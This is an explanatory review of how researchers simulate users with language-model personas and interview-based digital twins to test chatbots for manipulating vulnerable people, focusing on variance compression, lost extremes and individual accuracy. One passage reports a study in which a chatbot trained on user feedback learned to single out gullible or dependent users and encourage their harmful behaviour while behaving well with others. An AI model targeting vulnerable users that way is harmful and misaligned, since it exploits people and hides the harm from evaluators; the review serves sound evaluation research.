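# Interview-based agents and demographic personas as stand-ins for people susceptible to AI influence

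## Demographic personas, interview-based agents and susceptibility to influence

A simulated user is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation with another AI system. Researchers who want to know whether a chatbot can manipulate people, or make a fragile person worse, often test it on simulated users before, and sometimes instead of, recruiting human participants. One common stand-in is the demographic persona, a prompt that tells a language model to answer as a person with given traits such as age, sex, race, education and political party. An interview-based agent uses much more detail about a person. It is a language model given the transcript of a long interview with one real person and told to respond as that person.

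The choice between demographic personas and interview-based agents matters most for the people whom an AI system could most easily harm. They are few, and they may share their age, sex and political party with thousands of others who are not at particular risk.

### Why evaluators simulate users

Experimenters may not subject volunteers to strong manipulation just to measure its effects. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies of a Google DeepMind model with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. Because they consider it indefensible to induce real harm in an experiment, they deliberately kept the stakes low, measured shifts in belief and small commitments of money as indicators of a larger risk, and debriefed everyone afterwards. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of chatbots with hidden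 aims, also requires that its probes do no long-term harm. The problem is most serious for vulnerable people. *SusBench* (2025), a benchmark built around "dark patterns" (interface designs that trick people into choices), notes that testing a pattern on real people may be unethical when it exploits their psychological or emotional vulnerabilities.

Evaluators also use simulated participants because testing real people is expensive. Akbulut and colleagues found that results differed between public policy, finance and health, and between countries, so an evaluator cannot generalise from one test. Each new setting or model needs new participants. Simulation makes it affordable to test many combinations of conditions. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and 30 kinds of simulated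 psychiatric patient, which they regard as unethical or infeasible to do with real patients.

The ethical argument also rules out collecting the data needed to check the simulation. *SusBench* found that AI agents operating a web browser avoided dark patterns about as well as its human participants did, but those participants were young, well educated and used to shopping online. Researchers can gather such evidence most easily from the people they least need to simulate. Akbulut and colleagues are cautious about simulated users because manipulation succeeds only if it changes a real person's mind, so a test without people depends on how accurately it imitates them.

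### One person, two constructions

Take an invented woman, Marian, who is 67 and a retired bookkeeper. Park, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, build their demographic personas from five attributes: ideology, party, race, gender and age. Marian's would read:

> Ideologically, I describe myself as moderate. Politically, I am an independent. Racially, I am white. I am female. In terms of age, I am 67 years old.

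For the interview-based version, an AI interviewer would talk with her for about two hours. The script that Park and colleagues used has 99 questions, which they adapted from the American Voices Project, a US programme of long interviews about people's lives. The interviewer adds follow-up questions of its own, about 82 per person on average, and participants' answers came to roughly 6,500 words each. One scripted question asks for a story about a time in the past year when the person was struggling emotionally. Marian might say:

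> My husband did all the money. After he died I didn't have the password to anything. A man called from the bank, or he said the bank, and he was so patient that I stayed on the phone two hours. I lost four thousand dollars, and my son doesn't know how much it was.

The interviewer might then ask whether she handles calls differently now.

> I hang up on everybody. But the evenings are long, and I do talk to the computer. It never rushes me.

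The rest of the prompt is the same in both cases. In Park and colleagues' set-up, the prompt begins with a general instruction that the model is simulating a specific real survey respondent. The personal material follows, either the five lines or the whole transcript, and then up to four questions with their answer options. For a question about Marian's confidence in banks, the model returns only a short machine-readable record containing one of the listed options. In a conversation test, the model instead receives the chatbot's latest message and returns Marian's next one, and at the end it gives a rating on her behalf. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, had simulated users discuss a book or film with a chatbot for several turns and then asked how likely they were to read or watch it, on a scale from 1 to 4.

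The model has to supply everything about Marian that the five lines leave out, including whether she lives alone, has savings or has met a fraudster before. Every moderate, independent white woman of 67 yields the same prompt. As Lin and colleagues put it, a short persona defines a distribution over users rather than a single user. The transcript is specific to Marian, which makes the agent a digital twin, the usual name for a simulation of one specific real person. But the transcript still does not settle how she would respond to a chatbot that recommends an annuity. She has become suspicious of callers, which might lead her to reject the advice, but also fond of a machine that does not hurry her, which might lead her to accept it.

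Interviews are also expensive. Park and colleagues paid $90 to each of the 1,052 people who completed both rounds of their study, or about $95,000 before bonuses. The five lines cost almost nothing once a survey has recorded them.

The demographic approach goes back to *Out of One, Many* by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022; published in *Political Analysis* in 2023). They gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, thousands of first-person backstories based on real respondents to US surveys, and called the resulting artificial respondents a silicon sample. To correct for the skewed population of internet writers in GPT-3's training text, they took a representative mix of backstories from the surveys and used the model only to generate answers. They called a model's ability to reproduce the attitudes of human subgroups "algorithmic fidelity", and added that it did not imply the ability to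 simulate a specific individual. Later results have been uneven. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a literature in which the match with human averages varies widely by question and country, and *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that samples from the much newer GPT 5.4 still diverged meaningfully from human ones.

### Susceptibility is a difference between two outcomes

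Susceptibility is how much a given attempt at influence changes a given person's belief or behaviour, compared with what would have happened without it. In the potential outcomes notation statisticians use, it is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the person's outcome if the attempt takes place and Y(0) is their outcome if it does not. *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (Kim, Su and colleagues, 2026) defines an individual treatment effect in the same way. Suppose Marian would rate the annuity at 65 out of 100 after an evening with a chatbot that promotes it, and at 40 after an evening without one. Her susceptibility to that chatbot on that subject is 25 points.

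Susceptibility differs from opinion, which is a single outcome. If Marian's neighbour would rate the annuity at 90 whether or not a chatbot mentioned it, his opinion is extreme but his susceptibility is zero. Susceptibility also varies with the situation, so it isn't a fixed trait like gullibility or loneliness. A trait may help to predict it, but the loneliness that makes Marian more open to a patient chatbot may have no effect with a brusque one.

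A simulation can predict a person's opinions with small errors and still miss how much influence changes them. If a person would move from 40 to 50 and the simulation gives 45 both with and without the influence, each prediction is off by only 5 points, yet the simulated susceptibility is zero. Accuracy on survey questions therefore doesn't show how well a simulation predicts who can be influenced.

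Experimenters can't observe how the same person would respond at the same moment both with and without an attempt at influence, so they randomly assign people to groups. Akbulut and colleagues compared people who talked with the model to people who read static information cards, which gives an average effect for the group. A simulation seems to avoid this limit, because researchers can start the same persona twice and run it once with the attempt at influence and once without.

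Lin and colleagues show why this approach only partly avoids the problem. A language model simulating a user infers unstated facts about that user from everything in its prompt, including the conversation. In their example, two health-coaching chatbots each talk to a 30-year-old man simulated from the same description. One uses technical language about exercise, and the model plays a serious athlete; the other speaks in general terms, and the model plays someone less active. Let L be the persona, A the intervention, and X the person's full set of traits. The traits follow P(X | A=1, L) in one condition and P(X | A=0, L) in the other, and the difference in outcomes isolates the effect of the intervention only if those two distributions match.

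To detect this drift, Lin and colleagues asked the simulated users about things that a short conversation should not change, such as race and citizenship. The answers often differed between conditions, though the gap varied widely by model. In the survey experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status to the persona at first made the drift worse for several models. Adding religion, and then answers to questions closely tied to the topic, usually reduced it. This suggests that specific detail helps more than a longer list of demographics, and interviews can provide such detail. But the study did not test interview transcripts, so their advantage is still a reasonable guess.

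### Average, distribution, individual

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) distinguishes three levels at which simulated answers can match human ones. At the lowest level, the average simulated answer to a question equals the average human answer. Distributional fidelity also requires the distribution of simulated answers to have the same spread and shape as that of the human answers. Individual fidelity further requires each person's simulated answer to differ from the average as that person's own answer does. The same levels apply to susceptibility if we compare shifts in answers instead of the answers themselves.

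Imagine that 1,000 people talk to a manipulative chatbot. Fifty of them shift by 20 points and the other 950 do not move, so the mean shift is 50 × 20 / 1,000, or 1 point. Three simulations of the same people give these results:

| Simulation | Mean shift | People who shift by 20 points | Truly affected people among them | Levels passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves by 1 point | 1 point | 0 | 0 | Average |
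| The wrong 50 people move by 20 points | 1 point | 50 | 0 | Average, distribution |
| The right 50 people move by 20 points | 1 point | 50 | 50 | Average, distribution, individual |

An evaluator who looks only at the mean cannot tell the three apart. If a 10-point shift is enough to make someone hand over money, the chatbot harms 50 people, but the simulation in which everyone moves by 1 point shows no harm. Averages can also mislead about direction, because a treatment can have a positive average effect while making most people worse off (*Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects*, 2026).

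Scoring each person's prediction and averaging the errors does not fix the comparison. Predicting that everyone moves by 1 point gives an average error of 1.9 points per person, and predicting that the wrong 50 people move gives 2.0. Predicting that nobody moves scores better than either, at 1.0, because it is right about the 950 who don't move. Ahn and colleagues similarly point out that, in surveys, a prediction that is identical for every participant can score well. Of the 52 empirical papers they reviewed that apply simulated answers, 35 checked only the average. Checking only the average is a weak basis for work on harm, especially if simulated people vary less than real ones.

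Averages can also miss harm when the AI system singles out a vulnerable minority. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot to win approval from simulated users. In therapy-style conversations, some users had backgrounds that suggested gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when these users made up 2 per cent of the population, the chatbot learned to recognise them from those cues and encourage their harmful behaviour, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. An evaluator sampling users at random would see the problem in at most about one conversation in fifty.

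A simulation that reproduces the right overall distribution of outcomes is enough to count the people harmed in the population under test. It also needs to be accurate about individuals if the results will be used to protect those people or to estimate harm in a population with a different make-up. For example, if the simulation attributes harm to students when the people harmed are recently bereaved, the total may be correct, but the warnings would go to the wrong people.

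Human data can test the upper levels only in part. Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues (2021), in *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null*, showed that a randomised experiment can set confidence limits on the share of people whose effect exceeds any chosen threshold. These limits can depend heavily on the method. When Kim and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on teacher training, one test suggested that only a small minority of teachers had benefited, while their combined test suggested about half. The limits also don't identify which people were affected. Because researchers see each participant's outcome either with or without the treatment, but never both, they have to check individual susceptibility indirectly. For example, they can test whether the gap between treated and untreated groups is larger among the people a simulation ranks as most susceptible.

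### Stress tests and estimates of harm

How closely simulated users must match real people depends on the evaluator's claim. Williams and colleagues do not say how many real people resemble their gullible users, but their argument holds as long as a small fraction of users plausibly give that kind of feedback. Evaluators use a stress test like this to find out whether a system can behave harmfully towards a believable type of vulnerable person.

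Weilnhammer and colleagues took the same approach, crossing five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as reassurance or permission to do something risky. Each of the 30 constructed profiles represents a type of person rather than a real individual. Three psychiatrists developed the prompts, and the model playing the user was instructed to draw out a safety failure while staying in character. The scores measure the chatbot's replies, not whether a patient's beliefs or behaviour would have changed. The researchers say that the profiles are not calibrated digital twins and that the method does not predict risk for individuals.

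Estimating how many people come to harm takes more than a stress test. Suppose a test finds that a chatbot pushes isolated, recently bereaved users towards a bad investment in 8 conversations out of 10, and that half of the people it pushes would buy. With ten million users, the number harmed is 4,000 if one user in a thousand fits the profile and 80,000 if one in fifty does. The stress test supplies only the 8 in 10, which may well be inflated if the simulated user was told to provoke failures. The share of users who fit the profile has to come from data on the real population, and the share who would buy depends on their susceptibility.

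## Whether simulated samples vary as much as real people

A simulation can match the average human answer and still leave out the people at the extremes. To check for this, researchers divide the standard deviation of the simulated answers to each question by the standard deviation of the human answers, then average the ratios across many questions. At a ratio of 1, the simulated answers vary as much as the human ones, and at 0, every simulated person gives the same answer. A ratio below 1 is called variance compression. Since variance is the square of the standard deviation, a ratio of 0.5 means the simulated answers have a quarter of the human variance.

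Even if a simulated sample has the right spread of answers on every question, it can combine opinions in ways that real people don't. Views on unrelated subjects may be too strongly correlated, so that a person's opinion on climate policy predicts their opinion on health care for veterans. Views may also follow party too closely, which makes the members of each party nearly interchangeable. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found both faults in demographic personas, using three recent models and three US surveys. Opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as among humans, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers. GPT-6.1 Sol, the only frontier model of the three, had the worst figures on every measure.

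Correcting the spread does not remove these faults. On one of the surveys, Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated answers so that the totals for each question matched those of humans. Opinions on unrelated issues were still more correlated than in humans, by a factor of about 1.5 for one model and 2.4 for another. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most people form opinions issue by issue, and that only the politically engaged hold tightly consistent views. By that standard, the personas resemble a population of politically engaged people.

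Concern that simulated samples vary too little dates from early studies of ChatGPT. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had it adopt different personas and rate its feelings towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings came close to those in the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of US voters. But the ratings varied much less than human ones, and statistical models fitted to them sometimes reversed the survey's conclusions, as Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) recount in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*. Because these results come from an early chatbot, they are weak evidence of how large the problem is today. Researchers still often fail to check variance. Of the 14 simulation studies in Wu and colleagues' review that compared their output with human data, all examined averages but only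 nine examined variance.

### How much spread interviews restore

Park and colleagues used the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, to simulate the same 1,052 US adults from different material, so the results can be compared directly. The figures below come from attitude questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey.

| Measure | Demographic persona | Interview | Interview and survey answers | Participants |
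|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the average answer, in human standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread, as a ratio to the human spread | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Distance between simulated and human distributions, in answer steps | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Share of variation along one main dimension | 43% | 28% | 24% | 14% |
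| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The distance in the third row is how many answer options responses would have to move, on average, to turn the simulated distribution into the human one. It reflects differences in shape that a standard deviation can miss. The main dimension in the fifth row is the first principal component, the weighted combination of questions that captures the most variation. If its share were 100 per cent, a single score per person would determine every answer. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) used the same measure to compare 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey.

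Adding the interview and survey answers closes between 49 and 64 per cent of the gap on each row, but Park and colleagues found that every measure still differed reliably from the human value. Survey answers alone give a spread ratio of 0.83, almost the same as the 0.84 for interviews, so the improvement seems to come from having detailed information about the person in either form. When the model received only a paragraph that participants had written about themselves, the ratio fell to 0.56.

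The demographic personas gave the same answer for all 1,052 people on three questions, including one about general happiness. A sample like that contains nobody who is unusually unhappy, which is a serious defect if unhappiness makes people easier to influence.

The simulations also compressed variation more outside the attitude questions. On personality items, the spread ratio was 0.42 for demographic personas and 0.82 for the combined simulation. In economic games played for real money, the median ratios were 0.26 and 0.55. Attitude surveys may therefore make simulations look better at reproducing differences in behaviour than they are.

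Agents built from detailed questionnaires have also varied less than real people when tested on new material. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the human answers on 154 of 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant on 140 of these.

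The amount of compression depends heavily on the model and the set-up. When Park and colleagues ran their simulations with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the spread ratio was 0.94 for demographic personas, 0.93 for interviews and 0.91 for interviews combined with survey answers, so there was little compression for the interviews to correct. The GPT-4o version also used a different prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) found much more compression with GPT-4o. It gave the model short descriptions of people from 12 countries, including their values and religion, and measured a ratio of 0.58 on questions from the World Values Survey.

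Despite its wide spread in Park and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was about four percentage points less accurate about individuals than Opus 5.5. Its interview simulation also produced stronger correlations between questions, at 2.27 times the human level compared with 2.01 for Opus 5.5. When asked the same questions twice, it repeated its answer 79 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for Opus 5.5 and about 80 per cent for the participants. Some of GPT-4o's spread was therefore variation from one run to the next.

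### Why simulated answers bunch together

Some compression would appear even if the model made the best possible use of its information. Let Y be a person's answer and X everything that the prompt contains about that person. The total variance of the answers splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The term Var(E[Y | X]) is the variation that the information can predict, and E[Var(Y | X)] is the variation that remains among people with the same information. A simulation that always returns the best guess, E[Y | X], reproduces only the predictable part. If the prompt explains half of the variance, the spread ratio is √0.5, or about 0.71, even if the model makes no errors. On a multiple-choice question, the best guess is the most likely option instead of the mean, but the effect is usually similar.

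Park and colleagues' data suggest that this accounts for much of the compression. For each target question, they trained a conventional statistical model on other participants' answers, then used it to predict each person's answer from their demographics and remaining survey answers. Its predictions had a spread ratio of 0.85, about the same as the simulations built from interviews, surveys or both. A language model trained on the participants' answers but given only five demographic facts per person had a ratio of 0.71, almost identical to that of the untrained demographic personas.

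Scoring simulations on accuracy also encourages too little variation. In Ziaei's data, predicting that everyone gives their country's most common answer would be right 63.2 per cent of the time, with no variation within a country. None of the 16 models tested was that accurate. The most accurate one, which Ziaei had trained on survey answers, was right 57.9 per cent of the time. Its answers had half the spread of people's answers overall, but only 11 per cent for Nigeria.

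Limited information is only part of the explanation, because models also underuse the personal information they have. Peng and colleagues compare the model's default answer to a prior belief that personal information should update, but in their studies the information changed the answers too little. On a scale from 0 to 1, the digital twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information (an average difference of 0.175) than to those of the real people (0.252).

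Park and colleagues measured the model's default answers directly by running the same prompt 200 times with no information about any person. All 200 answers were identical on 83 per cent of the questions. Agents given demographic personas matched the default on 75 per cent of questions and the person they were supposed to represent on 61 per cent. Agents given interviews and survey answers matched the default on 64 per cent and the person on 73 per cent.

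When answers depart from the default, they often move towards a group stereotype. Peng and colleagues' twins were closer to twins built from demographics alone (a distance of 0.132) than to the default or the real people. Stereotyped answers differ more between groups and less within them, which helps to explain why compression and excessive party loyalty occur together.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, found this pattern in post-trained models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and act as assistants. They compared three of these with their base versions, which have only learned to predict text, on 59 economics questions. Differences between demographic groups were about twice as large in the post-trained models as among real people, and about 70 per cent as large in the base models. The post-trained models' free-text answers were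 also 8 to 14 times as similar to each other in their word pairs.

It is less certain which stage of training causes the compression, but the evidence points more strongly to post-training. Wu and colleagues blame the objective of predicting text, which favors common expressions over rare ones. If that were the main cause, base models should be compressed too, but the base version of Llama 3.1 70B in Ziaei's study had a spread ratio of 1.22, wider than the human answers. After the first stage of instruction training, the ratio was 0.59, and accuracy had risen by less than one percentage point. Some of the base model's extra spread was probably error, since its answers were also further from the real ones on average.

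Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model plays an assistant who plays the respondent, so the same character plays every simulated person. They add that post-training might instead just make output less random, and their experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

Base models are only a partial solution. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated human behaviour, found that they do better than instruction-trained models on questions that divide people, but worse where people mostly agree. They are also harder to use as simulated users in long conversations, and developers rarely release the base versions of their strongest models. Mixing several post-trained models may help less than expected. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) compared models on 1,310 questionnaire items and found that asking them to answer as a human reduced the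 variance between their answers by about 61 per cent.

### Random answers are not individual differences

Researchers can widen the spread of answers by making the model's output more random, but the added variation doesn't come from differences between people. A demographic persona of Marian, the retired bookkeeper, might express great confidence in banks on one run and hardly any on the next. The answers of a thousand such personas may vary as much as human answers do, but no persona has a stable attitude that could make it easier or harder to influence.

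Bang and colleagues separate the two kinds of variation by having each persona answer repeatedly. Let m be a persona's average answer and v the variance of its answers around that average. They define reliability as

Var(m) / (Var(m) + average of v)

Reliability is high when most of the variation in answers comes from differences between personas rather than from the same persona changing its answer. The benchmark is the test-retest correlation of real respondents, most of whom answered one of the surveys again after ten days.

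The researchers then tried the usual remedies for uniform answers, which were raising the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), telling the model that real people hold mixed views, and adding invented life stories. With Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, these changes weakened the excessive correlations, but reliability was only 33 to 59 per cent of the human level. Real respondents switched sides on an issue in 8.1 per cent of cases over the ten days, compared with 14.9 to 18.1 per cent for the personas. When the researchers forced the personas to answer consistently, most of the improvement in the correlations disappeared.

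A higher temperature adds noise in some models and changes almost nothing in others, depending on how concentrated their answers already are. Most personas that ran on Gemma 4, another open-weight model, already answered more consistently than people did, and raising the temperature changed little. Ziaei likewise found that raising it from 0 to 1 in the most accurate model changed only 3.7 per cent of answers and moved the spread ratio from 0.50 to 0.51.

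Bang and colleagues propose writing stable differences into each persona instead. Besides demographic facts, a latent-predisposition persona includes a level of interest in politics, priorities among six values, and how far its views on each issue depart from those of people with similar politics. A strong Democrat might be "somewhat more conservative" on climate policy and "noticeably more liberal" on bank regulation. Personas with little interest in politics depart from the party line more often, as Converse's account would predict.

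At 90 per cent of human reliability, these personas matched human correlations better than every alternative in all six combinations of open-weight model and survey. On Qwen, they changed sides in 7.4 per cent of cases, close to the human rate. Adding hobbies and daily routines in the same format made the correlations worse, so longer prompts do not explain the improvement. The gains were only partial with GPT-6.1 Sol.

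Bang and colleagues draw these predispositions at random, without looking at the real respondent's opinions. The method can therefore make the simulated public more realistic as a whole, but it cannot identify which 67-year-old independent distrusts banks. To simulate susceptibility to chatbots this way, researchers would need to know how it is distributed among real people, which nobody has yet measured.

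Noise is especially misleading when researchers measure susceptibility by running each persona once with an attempt at influence and once without. Suppose a persona's rating varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot has no effect. If the variation is normal and independent, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 10 × √2, or about 14 points. About 79 personas in 1,000 would seem to move 20 points or more toward the chatbot's position. To distinguish these personas from ones that do respond to the chatbot, researchers have to repeat both runs and average the results.

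### What compression does to the tail

A small loss of spread removes a large share of the most extreme people. Suppose a trait is normally distributed, the simulation gets its mean right, and r is the spread ratio. The share of simulated people more than k human standard deviations above the mean is then 1 − Φ(k / r), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With k = 2, the human share is 2.3 per cent. The simulated share is 1.1 per cent at a ratio of 0.87 and 0.2 per cent at 0.70.

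| Spread ratio | People per 100,000 above 2 human standard deviations | People per 100,000 above 3 human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (human) | 2,275 | 135 |
| 0.87 (interview and survey answers) | 1,076 | 28 |
| 0.84 (interview) | 863 | 18 |
| 0.70 (demographic persona) | 214 | 1 |

The combined simulation misses about half of the people more than two standard deviations above the mean and four-fifths of those more than three above it. Demographic personas miss nine-tenths of the first group and nearly all of the second. Both methods miss a larger share of the rarer people, which is a problem for research on vulnerable people.

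These ratios come from surveys of attitudes, so applying them to susceptibility is only an illustration. No one has measured the spread ratio for how much influence changes people, and it could be higher or lower. Even if each of two simulated outcomes has a realistic spread, the difference between them can vary too little from person to person, or too much because of noise, as in the example above. Simulated experiments also tend to exaggerate average effects.

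An error in the mean would also change the figures. The average size of this error in Park and colleagues' data was 0.31 human standard deviations. If the demographic personas' mean were too high by that amount, about 0.8 per cent of them would pass the two-standard-deviation mark, compared with only 0.05 per cent if it were too low by the same amount.

Real susceptibility may also be far from normally distributed. If most people barely respond to a chatbot and a few respond strongly, the standard deviation is a poor guide to how many are in danger. A simulation could have a spread ratio of 1 with nobody in the tail if half of its simulated people were one standard deviation above the mean and half were one below. Evaluators should therefore report both the ratio and the number of people beyond the threshold that matters for harm.

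Direct evidence on extreme answers is more limited, but it also suggests that simulated samples vary less than real people. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins*, gave 500 digital twins a ten-item questionnaire about distrust of the health care system. The twins chose the extreme options less often than a human sample did, and their spread ratios ranged from about 0.27 to 0.76 by item. The comparison is weak because the twins ran on GPT-4 and the human answers came from 400 Philadelphia jurors in a much older study, not from the people the twins represented.

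Vulnerability often depends on a combination of traits, so excessive correlation between traits also changes how many people appear to be at risk. Suppose 10 per cent of people are lonely and 10 per cent are unusually trusting of chatbots. If the correlation between the two is 0.12, the human average in Park and colleagues' attitude data, 2.1 per cent of people have both traits. If it is 0.36, the figure for demographic personas, 4.2 per cent do. The simulation would double the number of people with both traits and have too few with only one. The loss of extreme people can push the number with both traits back down, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

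*Overstating attitudes, ignoring networks* (Choi and Youn, 2026) compared simulated and human survey answers about believing and sharing false claims. Belief and sharing were more closely linked in the simulated answers than in the human ones. The simulated answers also depended too much on people's attitudes and behaviour, and very little on their personal networks. The surveys did not measure how far an attempt at influence changed belief or sharing. But a simulation with the same bias would probably miss people whose risk comes from their circumstances, such as a widow with no one nearby to ask about a suspicious offer.

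## Whether a simulation tracks the right individual

A simulated sample can contain the right number of suspicious or unhappy people but assign those traits to the wrong individuals. To check, researchers have to compare each simulated answer with the answer of the person it stands for. Peng and colleagues did this in their 19 new preregistered studies, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, using digital twins built from questionnaires instead of interviews. The topics included privacy, politics, luxury goods, hiring algorithms and the sharing of misinformation.

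The 1,784 participants belonged to a panel of US adults who had each spent nearly two and a half hours on the original questionnaires. Over half of the questions were about personality, and the rest covered demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences and well-known experiments on judgement. For each new study, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was given all of a person's earlier answers and then took the same survey as that person.

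### Accuracy and correlation

Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as 1 − d/R, where d is the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, and R is the range of the scale. If a person chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chooses 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome, then averaged these correlations across outcomes. The correlation for an outcome is high if people who gave higher answers than others have twins that did too.

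| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between the full twins and the demographic personas was not statistically significant. Even the model given no information about the individuals was only slightly less accurate. On a scale from 1 to 7, its average error would be about 1.6 points, compared with 1.5 for the full twins.

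The correlation rose more clearly as the model received more information. It was above zero even when the model had no information about the person, because some participants saw different versions of a question and the model responded to the wording. But a correlation of 0.197 is still low. Its square is about 0.04, so the twins' answers account for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people on a typical outcome.

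Other models have not done much better on people from this panel. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested six models on 17 tasks that the panel had completed earlier. Across people, most correlations between simulated and real answers were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce.

Correlation can rise while accuracy stays flat because a simulation can rank people more correctly without getting closer to their answers. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, an error of one point each. Twins with the full information might answer 3 and 5, which are still off by one point each, but the second person now scores higher than the first, as in reality.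 On the real question behind this example, the full information raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

For research on harm, the right measure depends on what the evaluator plans to do. Correct ranking is enough to decide which tenth of users should receive extra protection, but not whether a particular person will cross a dangerous threshold. If a score of 5 marked someone as at risk, the full twins in the example would wrongly flag the second person, despite ranking the two correctly.

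### The parts of an answer

Ahn and colleagues split each answer into four parts to find out what such simulations miss:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The item mean is the average human answer to a question. The person signal is how far someone's answers tend to lie above or below the average across all questions. The person-by-item signal is whatever else is stable in their answer to a particular question, such as a dislike of banks in someone who is otherwise fairly trusting. Noise is whatever changes when the same person answers the same question again.

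The invented figures below apply this to Marian, the retired bookkeeper, who rates her trust in three things from 0 to 100.

| Question | Item mean | Person signal | Person-by-item signal | Noise | Marian's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 50 | −5 | −25 | +2 | 22 |
| Doctors | 70 | −5 | +5 | −4 | 66 |
| Chatbots | 40 | −5 | +20 | +3 | 58 |

Predicting the item mean for every question gives errors of 28, 4 and 18 points, or 16.7 on average. A simulation that also accounted for Marian being slightly less trusting than most people would predict 45, 65 and 35, with an average error of 15.7. This adjustment hardly helps because she differs from most people mainly in distrusting banks and trusting chatbots. A simulation that also captured this person-by-item signal would be off by an average of 3 points, all of it noise.

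To measure these parts in real data, Ahn and colleagues used 49 questions that 2,057 members of the same panel had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. After removing the item means, they found that 61.2 per cent of the remaining variation between people was stable and 38.8 per cent was noise. The stable share consisted of 54.8 percentage points of person-by-item signal and only 6.4 points of person signal, so most of what distinguishes people on a given question is specific to that question.

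The tested simulation recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the much larger person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent of the person-by-item signal, so people's inconsistency doesn't fully explain the simulation's low figure.

The simulation did recover some real information about individuals. In the data from Peng's 19 studies, the simulated departures from the item mean explained 4.44 per cent of the variation in the human departures. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the predictions to other participants 10,000 times, the figure never exceeded 0.04 per cent.

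In all four datasets examined, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a scale of 100. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a simulation can distinguish between people. Evaluators testing a new chatbot could not use averages instead of simulations, because they would not have the human answers needed to calculate them.

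This difference has led researchers to opposite conclusions about similar simulations. Olivier Toubia and colleagues, who collected the panel's original answers, reported in 2025 that twins built from those answers were 88 per cent as accurate as people answering the same questions again. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that test, the twins scored 89.0 per cent, but predicting the average answer to each question for everyone scored 92.6 per cent.

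Training a model on human answers can make the simulated sample look more realistic while making it worse at representing individuals, so an evaluator who checks only the spread of answers may choose the worse model. Peng's team also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the panel's earlier answers. Ahn and colleagues found that its answers to the new studies had 93 per cent of the human spread, up from 63 per cent before training. But the person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points of the variation between people, and the typical gap between its average answers and the human averages grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

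Zhang and Ma saw a similar problem when they adjusted simulated answers to match the distribution of human answers. The adjustment consistently lowered the correlation across people.

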